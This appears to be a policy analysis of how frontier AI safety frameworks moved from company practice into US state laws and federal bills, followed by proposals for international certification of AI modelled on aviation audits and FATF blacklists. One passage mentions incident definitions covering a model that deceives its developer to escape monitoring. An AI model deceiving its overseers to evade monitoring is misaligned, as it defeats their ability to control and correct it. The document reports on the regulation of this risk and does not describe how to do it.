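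Governments that borrowed the text could still have learned something from the EU's arguments, impact studies or trouble agreeing on definitions. In that case, they borrowed it because it saved work and seemed well reasoned. They might equally have borrowed it because following the EU looked responsible. Simmons and colleagues accept that these motives become hard to tell apart when officials rely on a few familiar countries for their evidence.

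Earlier research found a mixture of the two. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied cuts in public employment in rich countries. Governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts had helped other economies, but largely ignored evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. They learned from other countries, but prevailing economic opinion shaped which evidence they accepted.

Competition is easier to identify in principle, but the mapping has only hints of it. A Canadian expert did not expect a general AI law and said the government preferred sector-by-sector rules because it prioritised commercialising AI. This would be evidence of diffusion through competition only if Canada had changed its approach after a rival relaxed its rules, and otherwise it is an ordinary domestic preference.

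The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk systems offers a better chance to tell learning from emulation. Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were still pending when the postponement took effect in July 2026. If their sponsors are learning from Europe, the bills should now allow more time or avoid duties that depend on unfinished standards, and committee records should mention the delay. If the sponsors are emulating Europe, they are more likely to keep the original European structure and timetable, or to drop them only when the EU does.

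## How safety rules for frontier AI spread from companies to law

The main American rule on frontier AI began as company policy, whereas most of the AI laws that governments copy began as another government's text. In 2023 a few developers began publishing safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. By July 2026 three states had passed laws that require large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and by December members of Congress had proposed measures that would go further.

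| Date | Text | What is binding | What it copied | What it dropped or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Nothing | Partly one another | Added capability tests tied to safeguards |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, 16 companies | Nothing | The company frameworks | Added a deadline and a promise to stop if risks were too high |
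| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework and following it | Company practice | Dropped the promise to stop; added incident reports and fines |
| December 2025, amended March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act | The same, from January 2027 | SB 53, much of it word for word | Dropped its own ban on unsafe releases; added faster reporting and a supervisory office |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | The same, from January 2028 | The California and New York laws | Added annual outside audits |
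| July 2026, revised by December | FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Nothing yet | The state laws | Added a federal power to block models |
| December 2026 | MONITOR Act, a bill, and SAFE AI Act, a draft | Nothing yet | A structure like FRONTIER's | Added licensing (MONITOR) or safety standards set by government (SAFE) |

### The first company frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In all three, the developer names dangerous capabilities, such as giving a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model has one of these capabilities, or comes close, the developer promises to put stronger safeguards in place before going further.

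Anthropic based its safety levels on those of biological laboratories. Its models at the time needed level 2 safeguards, while a model that could substantially help with such a weapon would need level 3, with better protection against theft and misuse. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The policy therefore affected the company's conduct before any law backed it, though it would have faced a much harder test if a result had held up an important release for months.

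Government attention explains these frameworks better than market pressure does, because such tests mostly protect people who aren't customers. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did. Developers could also see that regulation might be coming, and a company that has already written down its practice can offer that text to legislators when they start drafting.

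### Sixteen companies in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned the practice of a few companies into a shared promise. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories. They included the large American developers as well as Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Mistral of France.

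Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise is stronger than anything in the state laws that followed, but nobody could enforce it. The companies set their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they explained the change publicly. The two governments supplied a forum and a deadline, and the developers supplied the expertise and kept control of the content.

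The earlier Bletchley summit had already shown that companies might not keep such promises. Four developers agreed there to let the British institute test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of them had still not given the agreed access in late April 2024.

The Seoul signatories did better, though unevenly. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new signatories had brought the total to 20 by February 2025. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. They included nearly all the leading American developers and none of the Chinese signatories.

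METR found that the 12 frameworks covered much the same ground, including capability thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for halting work, but they agree much less on substance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. A low score shows how much a company can leave vague and still have a framework. It does not mean the company broke the promises it made in Seoul, because the criteria go well beyond them.

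It is harder for outsiders to measure whether companies follow their frameworks. The closest study covers an earlier set of voluntary commitments, which companies made to the White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping those commitments. The average score was a little over 50 percent, and the average for protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) was 17 percent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where they have reasons for secrecy.

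By then developers had also begun to qualify their promises. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Developers faced a prisoner's dilemma, and OpenAI would not promise to keep complying if others stopped.

### California makes the promise enforceable

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State bills then moved from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment described in July 2025.

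Newsom also convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, incorporated their findings into a new one, SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025).

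The duty to publish came from company practice. In the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". It also found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

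SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks of using their own models internally. They must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

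The law adds duties that the Seoul text lacked. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

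SB 53 left out the companies' promise to stop. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before deploying a model, but it doesn't forbid deploying a model that fails the review. If a developer's own framework promises not to deploy such a model, breaking that promise violates the law. A developer with a precise framework therefore faces more liability than one with a vague framework.

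The penalty is also small. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, caps it at $1 million per violation. Suppose a framework promises two months of testing, and each month of delay would cost the developer $50 million. Skipping the tests would save $100 million, so the maximum fine for one violation would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, though damage to its reputation might.

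Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence. Because AI changes quickly, regulating too early may entrench a bad policy, while regulating too late may leave people exposed to harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. But the report concludes that California will need stronger evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents.

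SB 53 appears to have come from campaigners who wanted a rule, a governor who had rejected a strong one, and experts who found a usable practice in the companies' own documents. The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, which does not support the idea that developers simply requested it. Nor could a wish for uniform rules have been the original motive, because no other state yet had a law of this kind for SB 53 to match.

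### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a statement published shortly before it took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition intensified. A new Frontier Compliance Framework would meet the law's requirements, and the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what Anthropic thought best practice should be.

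In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version, which Anthropic announced publicly, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The duty to follow its SB 53 framework did not preserve the promise, because Anthropic had placed the voluntary policy outside that framework.

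Anthropic may have divided the documents so that it could set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it fell short, or it may have wanted to keep its enforceable promises few. Either way, making a company liable for its own words gives its lawyers a reason to choose them carefully. Researchers could test how strong this effect is by counting the specific commitments in developers' frameworks from before and after January 2026. The law still partly covers Anthropic's voluntary policy, because SB 53 separately prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

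### New York copies the text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. New York's version was tougher. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that kept some of the original.

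The final text, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, clearly copies from California's law. It repeats California's finding about voluntary industry practice with only small changes of wording. It also lists the same ten subjects for a safety framework in the same order, changing little more than a hyphen and the cross-references. The final text drops the ban on unsafe releases and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

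New York strengthened some details. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers, who will pay for the supervision, and the department can write further rules. A developer that wants to report on internal risks less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can choose another reasonable schedule itself.

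Hochul's stated reason for the changes was uniformity. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, quotes her describing a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", but also reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Both accounts may be true, since companies that want one set of rules will also tend to prefer the weaker of two sets.

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect, so learning from results can't explain the copying. Her choice fits emulation of a respected text, encouraged by industry demand for uniformity. It may also have been partly defensive, because two states with the same text are harder to accuse of creating a patchwork. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies that month to identify and challenge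 "onerous" state AI laws.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Governor Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states while the federal government had no framework of its own. New York's governor signed the amended version of that state's law in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. By then, developers will have followed California's law for a year.

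### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires an annual outside audit, the first such requirement in the United States. The earliest version of New York's bill had also included an audit, but legislators removed it. Illinois adopted the idea a year later, once the rest of the text had become familiar.

The politics had also changed. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in May. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the bill's House sponsor alluded to Mythos at the signing, which Anthropic representatives attended. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

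OpenAI endorsed the bill too. On the day the House passed it, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI acknowledged that the states were starting to create a de facto national framework. This resembles the Brussels Effect within one country, because a company-wide framework is hard to split by state and legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market.

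Such laws can also apply to developers based outside the state. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard.

Auditors check whether a company has complied with its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it promised, but they would have no power to say that the tests were too easy. The audits do address the objection that nobody verifies compliance, but they will not begin until 1 January 2028. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the same starting date for the duty to publish a framework.

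### From state law to federal bills

Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers who thought the June House draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

The federal drafters changed some of what they took from the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, while the federal draft had no such condition. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also did not require actual harm, but it left out a case that the states include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. This omission is significant because such deception may be the earliest warning of a loss of control.

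In July the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, developers' main duties would be to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation says the act would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

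The bill's sponsors wanted national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to a bill summary described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. But the existing state laws were unusually similar, since New York had copied California and Illinois had followed both. Developers would probably have benefited more from avoiding future state laws that might be stricter than from reconciling the existing ones.

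By early December the proposals were stronger, and the attempt to override stricter state laws was gone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills now before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
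| **Who tests models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main control** | Power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Safety standards set by government |
| **Distinctive addition** | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
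| **Who put it forward** | Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |

The SAFE AI Act differs most from the company frameworks. It would have the government decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision every state law leaves to the developer. The government could also require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research, which would be a new rule. Of the practices from 2023, only testing before release would remain. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months.

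Schiff's argument for binding rules is another version of the prisoner's dilemma. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him on a "collective action problem that confronts the whole industry globally", in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their own promises, which supports his argument. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

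None of the three is close to becoming law. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but that incoming committee leaders are already competing over who will handle AI. They think the states may move faster.

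### Executive pressure without a published standard

Meanwhile, the Trump administration changed what developers released without using any of these texts. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

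This route has the enforcement that the state laws largely lack, since nearly three weeks off the market could cost a leading developer far more than a $1 million fine. But it has almost no set procedure. The administration has published no threshold that a model must stay below and no test it must pass, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the arrangement. Developers therefore can't know in advance what will satisfy the government, and outsiders can't judge whether officials treat rival companies alike.

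Secrecy also limits how far the practice can spread. New York could copy SB 53 because California had published it. Another government could copy the American demand for early access, but it would have to devise its own grounds for refusing a release. That would change if Congress passed the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues believe would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

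The administration has also used softer pressure. It backed an agreement with companies on safety principles that Trump called "morally binding", and a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they comply, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. There is no public standard for the audits, so their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish.

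### Did the rule suit the incumbents?

Critics of these laws can make a strong case that company practice became law because it suited the companies. Large developers already had frameworks, so they had to change little to comply. The laws let them choose their own thresholds, and the fines are trivial for them. Twice, a governor kept a legislature's ban on unsafe releases from becoming law, and in New York industry had pressed for the changes. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed laws that mostly required what they were already doing.

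The usual reply is that legislators had no other rules to draw on. No standards body had written a usable text on catastrophic risk, and governments were only beginning to learn how to test models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs that a consensus on publishing safety frameworks has survived the political retreat from heavier regulation. In California, advocacy groups with no commercial interest in the rule sponsored it. The pool of experts is also small. Since co-writing *Trust but Verify*, one expert has joined the California office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

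The lack of alternatives explains the form of the rule well. Even SB 1047, which most of the industry disliked, relied on developers to write their own safety protocols. But the lack of alternatives does not explain why the rule was weak, because both legislatures had already passed a ban on unsafe releases. Keeping the ban required no new science of evaluation, although applying it would have required difficult judgements about what risk is unreasonable. Industry resistance and governors' fear of harming the industry better explain why the ban was lost.

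The incumbents' interests also explain only part of the outcome. The revenue threshold exempts smaller rivals. Illinois added audits over an industry group's objection, and the federal proposals now include powers that no developer has put in its own framework. Saxena quotes Sam Liccardo, a California congressman, as saying that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and outside audits. The rule has advanced fastest where those two groups agree.

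The federal proposals go beyond that overlap, so the companies' response to them will help show why they accepted self-written frameworks. A developer that accepted them only because no better rule existed would probably be willing to let government thresholds replace its own as testing improves. A developer that wanted to stay in control would probably support more disclosure and audits but oppose any clause that lets someone else decide how safe a model has to be.

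## Making states adopt a standard: certification and market exclusion

No authority can impose a safety threshold on an unwilling state the way a legislature can on a developer. Governments that want a reluctant country to accept a harm-limiting standard therefore usually make compliance a condition of something the country values, such as landing rights, banking links or a supply of chips. The country may still refuse, but it then loses the benefit.

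### When exclusion works

Suppose that complying with a standard costs a state *C* a year, and that members of the scheme give certified states a benefit worth *B*. Inspectors catch a state that only pretends to comply with probability *q*, and it then loses the benefit. A state that stays out gets 0, one that complies gets *B* − *C*, and one that joins and cheats gets (1 − *q*)*B* on average. Honest compliance is the best choice if

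*C* < *qB*.

Suppose complying costs a state $2 billion a year, and the state earns $10 billion a year from the kind of trade the scheme covers. If excluded, it loses only the part of those earnings that comes from trade with members.

| Members' share of the state's trade | Loss if excluded | Expected loss from cheating, 50% detection | Expected loss from cheating, 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
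| 10% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 90% | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion |

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the state complies once members account for more than 40 percent of its trade. If they catch a quarter, it complies only once members account for more than 80 percent. If they catch fewer than a fifth, it will cheat even if every other country has joined. Below these thresholds the state does best to join and cheat, so a standard can have little effect even if many states join.

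The threat of exclusion makes a harm-limiting standard behave like a compatibility standard, because each new member makes membership worth more to the next. Both are also hard to start. The first member pays $2 billion and gains no protected trade, and it loses trade if it bans imports from everyone else. A few large markets can get past the threshold by joining together, but a few small ones probably can't. Members can also make joining easier by reducing *C*, for example by training another country's inspectors.

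### Aviation safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state supervises its aviation industry. It publishes the results but leaves the penalties to national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses this arrangement as one of its models for governing AI.

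The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to design its own assessments after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. Through its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA assesses a country's ability to supervise its airlines, not the airlines themselves. Assessors look at eight elements, including the country's aviation laws, the training of its technical staff and how it resolves safety problems.

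The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones or carry passengers under an American airline's flight code. According to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), the ratings do not apply to a foreign airline's domestic flights or its flights to third countries. The penalty is therefore milder than a ban and matters little to a country whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States.

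The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, after the country had been in Category 1 since 1996, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. By April 2025 the FAA had restored Costa Rica's rating, while Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2. The EU can go further than the United States by banning a single airline or every airline that a deficient state supervises. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum.

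ICAO also helps states comply. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, it sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train officials there, and the country resolved the safety concern.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of this, so the figures don't measure what the audits achieved. Aviation is also an easy case because a regulator can see which country an aircraft comes from and refuse to let it land, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

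### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issued the money-laundering blacklist of 2000, has about 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It has used a new listing process since 2010. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them. Countries on the "blacklist" face stricter checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

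In a talk on her book *The Bankers Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse explained how FATF's list can hurt a country despite having no legal force. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and these fines totaled nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks need a simple measure of which countries are risky, so they use the list. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and the country's banks then lobby their government for stricter laws.

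The number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015. Morse estimates that almost all listed countries adopt such a law within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of lost business, because FATF lists countries with weak laws and tells them what they must change to be removed. Unlisted countries, including Germany and Brazil, received no such ultimatum. But Morse also found that listed countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most to them, as the condition *C* < *qB* implies.

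Researchers disagree about how much listing costs a country. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse found that international banks moved money away from listed countries. Morse estimated that cross-border bank lending fell by about 14 percent, but missing data had reduced the sample to ten countries. Other researchers tested a much larger sample and found no significant effect on bank lending, foreign investment or World Bank aid. They argued that banks have many competing lists and can buy detailed information on individual clients.

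Two other studies do find a cost. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, report a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It also finds a drop when FATF publishes its decisions, which is harder to attribute to a country's existing problems. On balance, the evidence suggests that gray-listing has a cost, though probably a smaller one than many governments fear.

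A government acts on the loss it expects, so an exaggerated fear can change its laws as effectively as an accurate one. But a threat that relies on exaggeration may stop working once enough countries have been listed and found the damage bearable. Exclusion also has little force against countries that have already lost most of their access. Iran and North Korea remain on FATF's blacklist, and in October 2026 FATF was still calling on Iran to criminalise the financing of terrorism, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

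### Laws and conduct

FATF (2022) reviewed its own results and found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that practice had changed much less. Of the 120 countries it had assessed, 97 percent were no better than moderately effective at preventing money laundering through private businesses, and only 10 percent supervised those businesses effectively. Just over half had adequate rules on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9 percent applied them with substantial success. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach.

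Rich countries have the same problem. When FATF assessed Belgium under new procedures that put more weight on results, Belgium met 33 of 40 technical recommendations but was rated only "moderate" on nine of 11 measures of effectiveness, according to ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025).

Some governments do change what they enforce. FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list in October 2024 and removed it two years later, after a visit to check that the reforms were working. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits FATF Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the country had increased investigations and prosecutions and improved its supervision of banks.

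It is harder to show that crime falls as a result. Morse reports that terrorist attacks decline after a country adopts a strong law, but warns that countries may pass such laws at the same time as other measures. Research described in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) finds that terrorism is still increasing three years after a country's listing. Those results are preliminary, and countries with worsening terrorism may simply be more likely to be listed.

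FATF cannot fully control how banks respond, either. Morse describes banks pulling out of some small, poor countries altogether, which left Nauru and Vanuatu without international banking links for a time. An official trade ban would at least let governments write exemptions for such cases.

### A certification scheme for AI

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states whose AI rules meet a common minimum and whose regulators can enforce them. Member states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

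In one version, a state would have to adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Each government would normally prefer to leave punishing rule-breakers to the others. Here, a government that failed to punish them would lose market access itself, so members would need to coordinate to avoid enforcement.

Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version could also break down if a key market left. In the example above, suppose members account for 60 percent of a state's trade and inspectors catch half of all cheats. If a member that accounts for 25 percent leaves, the remaining 35 percent is below the threshold, and the state would gain more by cheating than by complying.

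The standards could require governments to license large data centres, companies that train large models, and the development and release of models above a computing threshold. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of this threshold, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report who was training frontier models.

National regulators would inspect companies, and the international body would inspect the regulators. This would keep commercial secrets within each country. A small country could ask the international body to monitor its companies directly instead of paying to build its own agency. The scheme would not cover military AI.

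### Agreeing on what to certify

The proposal assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have licensing and liability rules to harmonise. Three years later, Congress has passed no such law, and California and New York let developers set their own risk thresholds. A certificate based on those state laws would therefore show little about how safe American models are.

Trager and colleagues said their scheme requires enough consensus on minimum standards, so the lack of consensus doesn't refute it. Members could start with narrower duties, such as protecting models from theft and reporting serious incidents. FATF published its recommendations about a decade before it first named countries that didn't meet them.

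Another approach is to regulate something easier to measure than safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a proxy, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify what an ideal agreement should contain. But these limits become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a developer can do with 10²⁴ operations what used to take 10²⁵. The international body would need to know about such advances to keep the limit current, and the companies that make them have good reason to keep them secret.

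### Checking compliance

FATF's experience suggests that auditors can confirm fairly easily that a state has passed a law and set up an agency, but find it much harder to tell whether the agency does its job. This is harder still for AI, because a government may want its own developers to win a race and so supervise them lightly. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), once compared its inspections to those of a lift company, since people would put less trust in a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift. Leaving inspections to national regulators protects secrets, but gives other states less reason to trust the results.

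The IAEA checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. An AI inspector would likewise have to confirm what declared data centres were doing and look for undeclared ones. Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove that it followed a rule without revealing its model, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that this could take 500,000 times as much computation as the computation being checked. Existing methods also reveal the model's architecture, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

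Tracking chips may be more practical than inspecting models, but current export controls provide no way to do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips, detect smuggling through third countries, and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities, so the paper looks to mechanisms in the hardware.

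A larger penalty can make up for poor detection only to a point. Once every country has joined, *B* can't grow any further, and a state that still gains by cheating will comply only if detection improves or compliance becomes cheaper.

### Control of chips and markets

An import ban requires customs officers to know which goods contain AI from an uncertified country. They can identify a robot's manufacturer, but they can't easily tell which AI model helped design it or write its software. Open-weight models make this even harder. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is more difficult to control than physical products. Members might have to limit the ban to AI services sold directly to customers. This would make the ban enforceable, but an excluded state would lose less.

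Chips are easier to withhold because a few companies dominate parts of the supply chain, including the production of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a January 2025 framework extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models and sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for 18 close allies. The government later rescinded the framework but kept the legal authority behind it.

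The same paper shows how crude such controls can be when applied to models. After the Commerce Department's order in June 2026, Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. A certification scheme that worked this way would cut off its own members along with non-members.

More basically, the offer of chips encourages compliance only if a state can get them by complying. American controls already limit China's supply because of strategic rivalry, and Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for access to controlled exports. If China met every safety standard and still couldn't buy the chips, *B* would be close to zero for the country whose participation matters most after America's. Continued exclusion also gives China more reason to build its own supply, which would later weaken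 the threat of withholding chips.

### Willing great powers and rival designs

Trager and colleagues recognised that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. For example, a state might use a monitoring body to learn about its rivals' best models. They suggested reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. The seats would give the United States and China more control over the body, but would not give a reason to join to a government that prefers to stay ahead alone.

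Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, reply that a few major players could begin and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. This could work if the founders make up enough of the market. The EU could make access to its market conditional on compliance without American help, but it could not withhold most of the advanced chips. American officials may also see less need for a treaty if they think export controls and strong security will preserve their lead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that they might, at least for the short term.

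Other designs change who inspects and what non-members lose.

| Design | Who checks compliance | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | National regulators, audited by an international body | Trade in AI goods and, optionally, chips |
| IAEA-style agency with a Secure Chips Agreement | An international agency | The most advanced chips |
| Global export-control regime for chips | National export authorities, using shared lists | Chips above agreed limits |
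| Club of aligned states | The club's members | Whatever the members agree to withhold |

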